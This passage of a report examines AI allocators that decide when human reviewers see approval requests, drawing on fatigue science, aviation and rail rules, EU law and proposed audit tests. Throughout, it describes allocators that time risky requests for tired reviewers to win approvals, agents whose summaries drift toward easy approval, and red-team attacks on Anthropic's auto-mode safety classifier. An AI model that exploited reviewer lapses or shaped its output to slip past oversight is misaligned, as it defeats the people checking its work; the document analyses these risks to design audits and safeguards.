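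The method also assumes that accidental influence does little harm. In a simulation of content recommendation, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. Similarly, a long queue tires reviewers whether or not the allocator gains from their tiredness. The evidence for these methods comes from proofs and simulations, not trials with human reviewers.

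### Constraints compared with penalties

A penalty lets the allocator accept more missed faults in exchange for more approvals, while a constraint sets a limit it must respect however much it could gain. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that fixed penalties are often the wrong choice when a requirement isn't negotiable.

One reason to use a constraint instead of a penalty is that a penalty may not be able to produce the result the organisation wants. Suppose a hospital accepts some evening reviews but requires an overall catch rate of at least 70 per cent. In the ten-proposal example, up to a fifth of the reviews can then take place in the evening. If the penalty is too small, the allocator moves every review to the evening, and if it is larger, the allocator moves them all to the morning. At the exact threshold, every split scores the same. No penalty makes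 the allocator settle on a fifth, but a constraint can require the 70 per cent catch rate directly.

Ramirez and colleagues give a mathematical example in which the penalty fails in the same way. The task is to minimize cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit between 0 and 1. The correct answer is the x at which sin x equals the limit. If the designer instead adds a penalty of c times sin x to the objective, any c below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and any c above 1 gives x = 0, which satisfies the limit but makes cos x as large as possible.

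Finding a workable penalty can also take many attempts. In one test, which required at least half of a neural network's parameters to be zero, it took seven full training runs. A constrained method can solve the same problem in one run.

Constraints are also easier to audit. If a manager lowers the required catch rate from 70 to 60 per cent, anyone who reads the specification can object. In the earlier table, lowering the penalty from six approvals to four moves the requests from morning to evening, but the change looks like routine tuning.

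Many constrained methods still use a penalty internally but adjust it during training, as Zhang and colleagues do to enforce FALCON's limits on human work. Ramirez and colleagues accept that constrained problems can be hard to solve, that a limit met in training may not hold on new data, and that penalties suit preferences the organisation is willing to trade off. Setting a limit on the catch rate also requires measuring it.

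FALCON's limits apply only on average, so protecting a particular person on a particular evening takes a fixed rule like those in HAAS.

A minimum quota of human review can cause the problem it is supposed to prevent by forcing work onto a tired person. In a session of 200 cases with one expert, FALCON's lower limit of 55 per cent comes to 110 cases. On the fatigue curve from the earlier example, the expert becomes less accurate than a machine with 80 per cent accuracy after about 82 cases. The quota requires 28 more, and the expert gets only about 74 per cent of those right.

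Over all 110 cases, this expert averages about 90 per cent. Two experts with the same curve who took 55 cases each would average about 98 per cent. The organisation should therefore use the quota to decide how many people to employ, not how long to keep one person working. HAAS shows a similar effect in simulated software work, where fatigue rose sharply under the very strong rules because they gave whole categories of work to the person alone.

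Hard constraints can also conflict. If the rules require human review of every case, bar tired people from reviewing risky cases and forbid delaying urgent ones, there may be no permitted choice for a risky, urgent case late at night. The organisation should decide in advance whether it will call in another person, delay the case or allow a recorded exception, because otherwise the software's default will determine what happens.

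### Preserving the skill to check

Rest won't restore the catch rate of reviewers who have forgotten how to do the work. If lost skill lowers a fresh reviewer's catch rate from 80 to 70 per cent, the reviewer misses an extra half a fault, on average, in each batch of ten proposals.

Adding skill to the objective may have little effect. In HAAS, prolonged reliance on the machine lowers skill by 0.003 per cycle, or at most 0.018 over an eight-cycle run. Lost skill has a weight of 0.25 in the well-being measure, which has a weight of 0.40 in the allocator's score, so the score changes by less than 0.002. Real skill might decline faster or slower, but a small, gradual loss can easily have almost no effect on a weighted sum.

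HAAS also has a separate "tutor mode" that gives tasks back to people to prevent further loss. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar safeguard, in which people regularly do the underlying task without AI. They warn that an organisation may otherwise end up with nobody who understands the work well enough to oversee it.

A fixed share of unaided cases is easier to enforce than a term in the objective, but it takes time. If doing a case unaided takes four times as long as reviewing the machine's answer, having people do 5 per cent of cases unaided adds 15 per cent to their working time. Unaided work is also tiring, so people should do it after the day's riskiest reviews, on cases that someone else will check.

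## Limiting hours, review volume and data about workers

A safeguard in the allocator's objective works only if someone can measure missed faults, and those measurements are often late or sparse. An organisation can also set limits that apply regardless of how the allocator scores its choices, such as a maximum shift length or number of reviews. Airlines have long combined fixed limits with fatigue predictions, and their regulators have had to stop operators from treating a good prediction as permission to schedule more work.

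### How airlines predict fatigue

Airlines plan rosters weeks ahead, before they can test how alert anyone will be. Many use a biomathematical fatigue model, software that predicts alertness from sleep, time awake and time of day. These models often build on the two-process model that the sleep researcher Alexander Borbély proposed in 1982. In his model, sleep pressure rises while a person is awake and falls during sleep, and the body clock makes people sleepiest in the early hours of the morning.

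If S is sleep pressure on a scale from 0 to 1, S₀ is its value at the start of a period and t is the number of hours since then, a common version is:

- awake: S = 1 − (1 − S₀) · exp(−t/18.2)
- asleep: S = S₀ · exp(−t/4.2)

For a person who regularly sleeps from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., S is 0.09 on waking and 0.62 at bedtime. If that person gets up at 7 a.m. and then works a first night shift, S reaches 0.71 by 4 a.m. the next day. The body clock is then near its lowest point, so the model predicts much poorer alertness than at bedtime.

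*Fatigue management for flight crew members* (2024), guidance from Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), warns that fatigue models predict the risk for an average person, often use estimates of how long people slept, and leave out workload and stress. *Uses and Limitations of Biomathematical Fatigue Models* (2025), from the airlines' trade association IATA, says the models may detect lost sleep better than fatigue from workload and long duties. Such a model could therefore rate an office worker as alert after a good night's sleep and 150 consecutive reviews.

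### Scheduling up to the limit

Fixed duty limits apply whatever a model predicts. US rules, for example, limit a standard two-pilot crew to between 9 and 14 hours on duty, depending on start time and number of flights. Australian airlines can work within CASA's standard limits or apply to use their own. CASA's *Fatigue Risk Management System Handbook* (2025) requires an airline that wants its own limits to identify each one that is looser than the standard, reduce the added risk and monitor the results. CASA expects stronger evidence for looser limits.

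In its handbook, CASA warns that a good model score doesn't mean a schedule is free from fatigue, and rules out using a model's output to decide whether a flight goes ahead. Airlines also can't copy CASA's wider standard limits into their manuals without assessing the hazards of their own operations. CASA says it can set those limits wide only because it relies on airlines to manage fatigue within them.

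A captain may extend a duty past its limit when something unforeseen happens, after checking that every crew member feels fit to continue. To stop airlines from depending on this exception, CASA advises keeping extensions to fewer than 5 per cent of similar duties. In its example, an airline plans 45 minutes on the ground at an airport where a third of stops take 75 minutes. That delay is predictable, so the airline should change the roster. An organisation that lets tired reviewers handle urgent cases could use the same test. If it uses the exception for more than 5 per cent of evening cases, it probably needs more evening staff.

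Many Australian rail operators treated a fatigue score below 80 in a program called FAID as safe, according to *Use of bio-mathematical models in managing risks of human fatigue* (2010), an alert from ITSR, then the New South Wales transport safety regulator. FAID calculates its score from the past seven days' working hours, giving more weight to hours that cut into sleep. The threshold came from research on people kept awake for 21 to 22 hours, who performed about as badly as people over a common drink-driving limit. Shift workers more often lose some sleep every day, which affects them differently.

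ITSR compared two rosters of 14 consecutive night shifts.

| Shift | Peak FAID score | Estimated sleep |
|---|---|---|
| 21:30 to 05:30 | 100 | 4.3 hours |
| 23:30 to 05:30 | 79 | 4.6 hours |

FAID's developers said that scores between 80 and 100 carry some risk and can't be called safe or unsafe without knowing the work. Starting two hours later moves the roster from the top of that range to just below 80, which is supposedly safe, but adds only 18 minutes of estimated sleep. A scheduler required to fill as many night hours as possible while keeping scores below 80 could choose the later roster and report full compliance.

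Software can search for such schedules much faster than a human planner. IATA warns that combining an optimiser with a fatigue model is not the same as managing fatigue risk. ITSR recommends grouping scores into narrow bands, because a wide band such as 40 to 80 can hide a cluster just below the limit. An auditor could look for a similar cluster in an allocator's fatigue estimates.

### Why more review can catch less

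Limiting a person's hours doesn't limit how much they have to check in each hour. Suppose a machine produces 200 proposals, of which 10 are faulty, and a screening tool ranks them by risk, placing eight of the faulty ones in the top 50. A reviewer who checks only those 50 and catches 80 per cent of the faulty ones stops 6.4 on average, while a reviewer who checks all 200 and catches 30 per cent stops 3.

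Much of the advantage comes from the screening tool. If the organisation chose 50 proposals at random, they would contain 2.5 faults on average, of which the reviewer would stop 2. The cap works better than full review only if the tool places at least four of the ten faults in the top 50.

The order of the work matters too. Suppose the reviewer checks all 200 items in order of risk and catches 80 per cent of the faults in the first 50, but then tires so badly that the catch rate over the whole queue would average 30 per cent if the faults were evenly spread. The catch rate for the last 150 is then about 13 per cent. Reviewing those 150 items stops about 0.3 more faults and leaves the reviewer tired for whatever comes next. A cap helps more if seeing 200 items waiting makes people skim from the start.

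These catch rates are invented, and a cap can also reduce the number of faults caught. A reviewer who caught 80 per cent throughout would stop eight faults by checking everything. The English screening experts' cancer detection stayed roughly level over 200 readings, which is a reason to measure any decline before setting a cap. Four fresh reviewers with 50 proposals each would also stop eight faults, so an organisation that can afford more people may not need to leave anything unchecked.

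Someone also has to monitor the 150 proposals below the cut-off. In the example, two faults remain there, and the reviewer can't discover that the tool missed them. Regularly checking a random sample would show whether the tool is getting worse, but only slowly, because a sample of 15 would contain 0.2 faults on average.

### Caps, breaks and rotation

Some evidence from real work suggests that people pay less attention to warnings when they receive many of them. In 2017, the health researcher Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that primary-care clinicians became less likely to accept alerts in their software as they received more of them, especially when alerts repeated. This supports removing repetitive requests, but it doesn't show that any particular daily cap is best.

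An allocator can obey a cap and still defeat its purpose. If the cap counts requests, the allocator can bundle four proposals into one. If the allocator also ranks the proposals, it can fill the 50 places with those people are most likely to approve. The cap should therefore count the material a person must check, and a separate tool should rank that material by the likelihood and severity of a fault. A minimum time per case would also help, since a fast pace contributed to the decline among airport baggage screeners.

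The evidence for breaks is better, although much of it concerns how people feel. In a 2022 meta-analysis of 22 samples, Patricia Albulescu and colleagues found that breaks of up to ten minutes reduced fatigue and increased energy. The average effect on performance was small and could have been due to chance, but longer breaks helped performance more. Philip Tucker and colleagues reported in 2003 that the risk of injury at a car assembly plant roughly doubled between the first half hour after a break and the last half hour before the next. Injuries on an assembly line differ from missed faults on a screen, but they are a direct measure of harm.

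An allocator that gains from approvals should not decide when reviewers take breaks, because it could postpone breaks whenever people are approving quickly. A timetable set in advance avoids this. Under EU aviation security rules, for example, people who screen cabin baggage should not normally review X-ray images for more than 20 minutes at a time.

Rotation moves people to other work before their attention fades. Mitchell and colleagues recommend switching between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI, and sharing oversight of long jobs across several people, but they have not tested these proposals. The closest experimental support is the flight simulator study in which people noticed more failures after ten minutes of manual control, but it did not test rotation over a full working day.

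Switching people also has a drawback, because the newcomer doesn't know what has happened. On long flights with spare pilots, CASA advises a thorough briefing before crew members change places. It also suggests keeping people away from the controls and safety decisions for 15 minutes after they wake. A reviewer who takes over a half-finished agent task similarly needs time to understand it before the next approval request arrives.

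### Automatic checks in place of routine approvals

If people review less, a program can check some of what they no longer review. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's main subscription plans have started in auto mode by default. A second AI model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user and tries to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

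The change did not remove people completely. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, organisations can set rules that require approval for particular tools in every mode. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, the classifier stopped 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed. Adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The testers' routine reviews therefore added almost nothing, although a rested expert who reviewed a few selected commands might add much more.

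Relying on the classifier makes its blind spots more important, because one weakness affects every session that uses it, whereas different people overlook different things. The safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples and helped Anthropic improve it, which lowered the miss rate from 12 to 7 per cent. In a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier version had caught. Developers therefore need to repeat the tests after each update, with examples they haven't used to improve the classifier.

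The return to manual approval can also come after the user has stopped following the work, since long sessions are more likely to reach 20 blocks. The remaining requests are more likely to be dangerous than ordinary prompts, which could make users more alert, but Anthropic's announcement does not report how well users judge them. A safer fallback would pause the task and summarize the blocked actions for the user before asking for any approval.

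Another objection is that people who rarely check lose the skill to do it. Mitchell and colleagues worry that newcomers may never develop it. They recommend supplementing human review with automatic checks for properties that don't require judgement. Anthropic's classifier goes further by judging whether an action fits what the user wanted. Regular practice on selected cases could preserve some skill without bringing back hundreds of prompts.

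Auto mode also makes responsibility less clear. Manual approval leaves a record of which user approved each action, though this is misleading if the user clicked without reading. Auto mode removes the user's approval from the record without naming anyone else. An organisation can name someone responsible for choosing the mode and someone who accepts the finished work, and record which version of the classifier allowed each action.

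Fewer prompts don't always mean less to review. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25 per cent more pull requests, which are sets of proposed code changes. More productive teams may have adopted it sooner. But if auto mode causes the increase, a colleague who used to review 40 pull requests a week will now receive 50, so the organisation still needs a limit on review volume.

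### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest operating requirements for "high-risk" systems. In employment, these include systems that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or that monitor and evaluate workers. A system that allocates tasks using a model of each worker's fatigue or trust would probably qualify, but one that sorts cases only by difficulty might not.

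Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect problems and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Act also requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

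Awareness is a weak remedy for automation bias, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. Article 14 also sets no maximum number of reviews, minimum time per case or required catch rate. It does not settle whether a warning and a training course are enough, as an organisation could argue, or whether a reviewer with 200 cases an hour lacks the support to oversee anything, as a regulator could reply.

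These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed many of the Act's obligations.

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Original bans, including workplace emotion recognition and exploiting vulnerabilities | February 2, 2025 |
| High-risk systems in areas such as employment, including human oversight | December 2, 2027 |
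| High-risk systems built into certain regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives August 2026 as the original date for most high-risk systems. Robots and other machines will follow separate machinery rules, which must include equivalent AI requirements by August 2, 2028. A high-risk system already on the market before the new obligations apply to it is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore keep using an older allocator for years without meeting the obligations, although public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

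The ban on emotion recognition at work already applies, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains that emotion recognition systems infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as facial expressions. *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*, on ai-act-law.eu, treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, and gives the example of a system that detects tiredness in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents.

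The emotion-recognition ban probably does not cover a camera that detects drooping eyelids, but it may cover one that detects boredom or frustration. Whether the ban applies depends on what the system infers, so it would apply the same way if an employer used a fatigue estimate to give a reviewer a break or to send that reviewer another approval request.

The Act's rule on exploiting vulnerabilities seems closer to the problem. It bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities with the aim or effect of substantially distorting their behaviour, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A developer could therefore break the rule without intending to. But it covers only vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, not ordinary tiredness after ten hours of work. The Act separately bans certain manipulative techniques, but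 it is uncertain whether choosing what time to send a request would count as one.

### Platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive deals more directly with software that manages people, and covers digital labour platforms such as ride-hailing and delivery apps. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law. It prohibits platforms from using automated systems to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, to read private conversations, or to collect personal data while the person is neither working nor offering to work. Platforms also may not use personal data to infer someone's health.

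A platform can't safely rely on the AI Act's treatment of fatigue here. Eyelid movements may indicate a physical state, but mental exhaustion could also count as a psychological state or reveal something about a worker's health. Counting hours driven is less intrusive and much less likely to raise these questions.

Platforms that employ their workers must also assess how automated systems affect safety, including the risks of accidents and psychological strain. They may not use those systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their physical or mental health. These duties concern a system's effects on workers, so they could cover fatigue-related scheduling that the vulnerability rule misses. For example, if a dispatch system queues another ride just as a tired driver wants to stop, the driver's lawyer could argue that it creates undue pressure. Hospital radiologists and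 office reviewers don't get this protection unless they work through a platform.

### Australia regulates the schedule

Australian transport regulators regulate the work schedule itself. The Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) sets limits that apply whether a person, a spreadsheet or an AI system produced the roster. An airline that wants looser limits has to justify them, so CASA doesn't have to prove that the software exploited anyone's fatigue.

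The rail law that ITSR described in 2010 combined limits on train drivers' hours with a general duty to make operations as safe as reasonably practicable. The hour limits ignored the time of day and did not restrict night work, so ITSR told operators that staying within them was not enough. A similar duty for AI-assisted review would require an employer to consider how many cases reviewers handle and how much time they have for each, even if every shift was legal.

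The EU's Working Time Directive also limits hours. It generally requires at least 11 hours of rest a day, a break when someone works more than six hours and an average working week of no more than 48 hours. An allocator can't break these limits to improve its score, but it can still fill a legal eight-hour day with more reviews than anyone can do properly. Australia's detailed fatigue rules for pilots and train drivers don't protect office reviewers from this either.

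### The cost of measuring fatigue

An employer can enforce a cap or a scheduled break with a counter and a clock, but adjusting work to each person's fatigue takes more data. *How Can We Improve Fatigue Forecasting in Safety Critical Industries?* argues that models can improve by learning how fatigue differs between people and workforces. But the more an employer learns about a worker's sleep, pulse or attention, the more information it can use for other purposes.

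Mitchell and colleagues call monitoring reviewers a form of workplace surveillance and warn that employers could reuse the data in performance evaluations. Such reuse would also make the data less reliable. A worker who expects to lose shifts after a bad fatigue reading has a reason to hide poor sleep, and a reviewer whose speed is monitored may leave each case open longer without reading it.

Even a reasonably good fatigue detector can wrongly flag many people. If it flags 80 per cent of tired people and 20 per cent of rested people, and one person in ten is tired, only 31 per cent of the people it flags are tired. An unnecessary ten-minute break does little harm, but losing a paid shift could be serious. The consequences of a flag should therefore be mild, with no loss of pay, at least until someone has confirmed it.

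CASA says that airlines should collect fatigue data only from volunteers, without financial or other pressure to take part. That standard is hard to meet when the allocator requires a fatigue reading before it assigns any work. EU data protection law creates a similar difficulty, because it gives health data special protection and workers often can't freely refuse an employer's request. An allocator should give people who decline monitoring a normal workload with standard breaks, not fewer shifts.

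Sensors seem hard to justify for most office reviewers. Estimating how much one screening expert's accuracy declines could take more than a decade of that person's records, so an employer might collect intimate data for years without learning much about the person's errors. Sensors are easier to justify for pilots or drivers, because a few seconds of sleep can kill people. An office can start by recording hours, case counts and time since the last break, and collect more only if those records aren't enough to control a serious risk.

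Deleting this data at the end of each shift would protect privacy but also remove the evidence that an allocator had been sending its requests to tired people. An organisation can instead keep the timing and workload records under coded identities, delete the raw sensor readings, and give an independent auditor access that line managers don't have.

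## Testing whether an allocator gains from human lapses

An organisation can respect every limit on hours and volume and still run an allocator that scores better when people miss faults. An auditor can't detect this from approval records, and has to find out which cases reach tired people, how many faults they catch, and whether the allocator's score depends on the faults they miss. Most of the steps below have a precedent, often in airport security, but nobody seems to have published an audit of a working allocator that combines them.

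### What to record

For each case, the auditor needs:

- the risk of the case, scored before the allocator assigns it
- the time the case was ready for review and the time the allocator sent it
- the person's recent load, such as hours on shift and cases since the last break
- the recommendation the person saw, with its exact wording
- the person's response, how long it took and what evidence they opened
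- the outcome, as someone else established it later

The risk score should come from a separate tool, because an allocator that rates its own cases could label a dangerous one as routine. The log should also record who else was on duty, since sending a case to a tired reviewer is weak evidence of exploitation if everyone available was tired.

### Test one: do risky cases reach tired people?

The first test is whether tired reviewers receive more risky cases than they would under random assignment. Suppose a hospital reviews 1,000 cases in a month, 100 of them risky, and 30 per cent of all cases go to reviewers who count as tired under a definition the auditor fixed in advance. Random assignment would send about 30 risky cases to tired reviewers, and rarely more than 39, but the log shows that they received 45.

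A daily peak in demand could produce the same number even if the allocator doesn't exploit fatigue. Suppose 600 of the cases arrive in the morning, when 10 per cent of cases go to tired reviewers, and 400 arrive in the evening, when 60 per cent do. If 40 of the risky cases arrive in the morning and 60 in the evening, random assignment within each half of the day would send an average of 40 risky cases to tired reviewers, 4 in the morning and 36 in the evening. The observed 45 is well within the range expected by chance.

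That correction is fair only if the risky cases arrived in the evening. If 20 of the 60 were ready in the morning and the allocator held them back, comparing evening cases with each other hides the behaviour the auditor is looking for. If the auditor instead groups cases by when they were ready, about 30 of the risky ones should have gone to tired reviewers, and the actual count of 45 looks suspicious again.

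The delay could still have a good reason, such as a missing laboratory result. Randomising the timing can test this. For each non-urgent case, a coin flip decides whether the allocator chooses the time or a simple rule sends the case to a random available reviewer as soon as it is ready. Both groups contain the same mix of cases and arrival times. Faults get through equally often in both groups if demand explains the pattern, but more often in the allocator's group if it is choosing times when reviewers are more likely to miss them. Randomising whole days instead of single cases may be safer, because one case can tire a reviewer for the next.

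In the earlier ten-proposal example, when an allocator holds everything until the evening, 35 per cent of all proposals are faulty but get through. Under the simple rule, the figure is 22.5 per cent if proposals become ready equally often in the morning and evening. Detecting that difference takes about 200 checked proposals in each group. If only 3 per cent of proposals were faulty, it would take about 4,700 in each group.

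A less expensive test is to replay the logged cases through another policy, such as a simple rule, and count how many risky ones would have reached tired people. A demand peak affects both policies, so a large difference between their counts suggests that the allocator's choices are responsible. The auditor has to recalculate each reviewer's workload during the replay, because a policy that sends a reviewer fewer cases also leaves that reviewer less tired.

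A replay usually can't show what people would have answered if the tasks had been allocated differently. Mou and colleagues could replay real answers because each of their annotators had labelled every image in the test sequence, so an answer existed whichever images the system deferred. A hospital log contains a radiologist's answers only for the cases that radiologist received, at the hour they received them.

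### Test two: how many planted faults do people catch?

To measure the effect of tiredness, the auditor plants faults and calculates how often reviewers catch them at different workloads. Airports use a similar method called threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to between 1 and 4 per cent of passengers' bags. When the screener raises the alarm, the system reveals that the threat was fictional, and the screener inspects the bag again without the added image. An office needs a similar step so that the planted fault never takes effect and the real proposal still gets reviewed.

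Fake threats projected into X-ray images can reveal fatigue during normal work. Buser's *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (2023) reports that in a four-month field study, screeners' hit rate (the share of threats they detected) fell over a session only when the pace of work was fast. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, reports a similar decline at busy checkpoints after ten minutes. Auditors should therefore group results from seeded faults by pace of work as well as by time on task.

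#### Rare faults are easier to miss

In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, cited in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may exaggerate the effect.

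Seeding, or planting faulty proposals to test reviewers, can change how often reviewers catch faults. If 1 per cent of proposals are faulty and the auditor plants faults in another 2 per cent, reviewers meet faults about three times as often and may become more willing to object. They could then catch a larger share of faults during the audit than they usually do. This is less of a problem if the organisation seeds permanently, as airports do.

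*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on students searching for a letter T among Ls. Adding trials with known targets helped them find more of the other Ts. When there were two kinds of target, students improved mainly at finding the kind that appeared more often in the added trials. Similarly, a reviewer who often sees seeded errors in invoice amounts may get better at spotting wrong amounts but not fake suppliers. The seeded errors should cover the faults that matter most, and a good result on one kind is only weak evidence of how well reviewers catch the others.

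Seeding the work with test cases is also a poor reason to drop a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that seeding did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images.

In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, feedback after every trial was associated with a larger shift towards reporting nothing, probably because most of the messages confirmed that nothing was there. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on the added trials, and it improved detection. An auditor could therefore give reviewers feedback on each seeded fault without confirming every ordinary approval.

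#### How many seeded faults the test needs

Suppose the auditor wants to distinguish a catch rate of 17 per cent early in a session from 5 per cent late in it, the rates Anthropic reported for testers of its coding agent. With p₁ and p₂ as the two rates and p̄ as their average, the number of seeded faults needed in each condition is:

n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

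The 1.96 sets a two-sided significance level of 5 per cent, which is the chance of finding a difference when none exists. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With p₁ = 0.17, p₂ = 0.05 and p̄ = 0.11, n is about 105, or 210 seeded faults in total.

A reviewer who handles 100 cases a day, 2 per cent of them with planted faults, sees two planted faults a day. If half of these fall late in sessions, a team of ten can finish the test in about two working weeks, while one person would need about five months. The formula treats each response as independent, but ten reviewers who answer 21 times each provide somewhat less information than 210 different people, so the auditor should collect more than 210 responses.

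The number of seeded faults needed depends heavily on the size of the drop. Detecting a drop from 80 to 30 per cent would take only about 15 in each condition, far fewer than the smaller drop in the breast-screening calculation requires.

Judging individuals takes more data than comparing conditions. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport. They estimated reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them. When the average hit rate was below 90 per cent, about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. If the score affects someone's job, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average.

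#### Whether the planted faults resemble real ones

Airports can check screeners' results on projected threats against covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues found that screeners who detected more projected threats also did better in nearly 1,200 covert tests. Screeners with a hit rate one standard deviation higher had almost 1.5 times the odds of passing. But screeners caught a larger share of the projected threats than of the real items, so the catch rate for seeded faults is better for comparing conditions than for estimating how many real faults get through.

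Some seeded faults are easy to spot because they look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images and judged that about a third contained a visible flaw, such as a gun passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed a threat where no attacker would hide it. The share was 65 per cent for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8 per cent for those projected onto closed bags. An organisation can avoid much of this problem by reusing real faults it caught earlier.

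A separate program should plant the faults at random, without giving the allocator access to the list of cases that contain them. Otherwise the allocator could learn to send those cases to rested reviewers, which would inflate the measured catch rate.

### Test three: does the score depend on people being tired?

A low catch rate late in the day shows that the allocator could exploit tired reviewers, but not that it does. In the third test, the auditor can remove every input that carries information about the reviewer's state, or replace the tired reviewers with fresh ones in a simulation. The auditor then compares the allocator's score with the true outcomes. The ten-proposal example shows what to expect if an allocator without those inputs picks the time at random.

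| Allocator's reward | Condition | Allocator's score | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | Normal | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Approvals | No information about the reviewer | 7.25 | 7.75 |
| Approvals | Fresh reviewers only | 6 | 9 |
| Correct outcomes | Normal | 9 | 9 |
| Correct outcomes | No information about the reviewer | 7.75 | 7.75 |
| Correct outcomes | Fresh reviewers only | 9 | 9 |

An allocator may be gaining from human lapses if removing its information about the reviewer lowers its score but improves the true outcomes. If the allocator is protective, removing that information makes both worse. Mou and colleagues' simulations fit this protective pattern, since accuracy was lower when the system ignored time.

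Switching to fresh reviewers lowers the approval count even for an allocator that picks its times at random, from 7.25 to 6 in the example. The drop therefore shows that the score rewards lapses, but not that the allocator seeks them out. Removing the inputs about people shows whether the allocator uses them to find moments when reviewers are likely to lapse.

Removing inputs can also miss exploitation if the auditor deletes a fatigue score but leaves indirect clues, such as queue length. It will not catch an allocator that sends everything in the evening, and randomised timing is the better test for that case.

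Blanking an input can make a trained model behave erratically, so the auditor should retrain the allocator without the inputs or shuffle their values between cases so that each value still looks plausible. The simulated reviewers should catch faults at the rates measured with seeded faults. If the simulation assumes that people stay alert, the allocator will pass the test however it assigns tasks.

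### Monitoring after launch

An allocator that passes testing before launch can change when developers retrain it, and reviewers may come to trust it more. Mitchell and colleagues list several measures of how well people oversee AI agents, and an organisation could track four of them from ordinary logs.

| Measure | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | It falls while approvals hold steady, or fails to rise when the work gets more complex | Reviewers have become faster with practice |
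| Override rate | People disagree with the system less as a session goes on or as the work gets more complex | The system's proposals have improved |
| Requests for evidence | People don't ask for more information when the stakes rise | The proposal already includes the evidence |
| The system's style | Its output becomes more confident or easier to skim as users tire | Designers shorten late summaries deliberately |

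Mitchell and colleagues present the last two measures as new. The other two, review time and override rates, come from earlier research. The paper doesn't test any of the four on people who supervise agents, so for now they can give reason to investigate but can't prove that oversight has failed.

Seeded faults can help to interpret changes in review time. If review time falls by a third and reviewers still catch the same share of seeded faults, they have probably just become more efficient. If the catch rate falls too, the organisation has a problem whatever the cause.

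The change in style matters most for exploitation because it could be an early sign of the feedback loop in which training on tired people's approvals makes an agent's work easier to approve without scrutiny. To test for this change, an auditor could give the system the same cases with signs of a tired user and with signs of a fresh one, then compare the summaries. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest checking an agent's summaries against the raw record of its actions. A short summary may help a tired reader if it still mentions the deleted files, but leaving them out is a serious fault.

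### False alarms, gaming and consent

A dashboard that tracks many people will raise some alarms by chance. An organisation that tests 40 reviewers on four measures each week, at a 5 per cent significance level, should expect about eight false alarms a week even if nothing has changed. It can reduce them by testing the team as a whole, fixing the thresholds in advance and confirming each alarm with new data.

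Individual scores are especially noisy. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 seeded faults (80 per cent) could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 58 to 92 per cent, so a few missed faults are a poor reason to discipline anyone.

Seeding can also make reviewers reject more sound proposals, so the auditor should track those rejections alongside the catch rate. Buser and colleagues also point out that a screener may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system reveals that the alarm did not involve a projected threat. A reviewer who learns that a suspicious proposal wasn't a test could likewise wrongly assume that it is sound.

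Reviewers, managers and vendors all have reasons to game the results. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the average hit rate rose over four years. Screeners may have improved, but they may also have come to recognise the test images. The airport replaced at least a tenth of these each year. An auditor should retire seeded faults that nearly everyone catches, because people may have memorised them and they no longer help to distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones.

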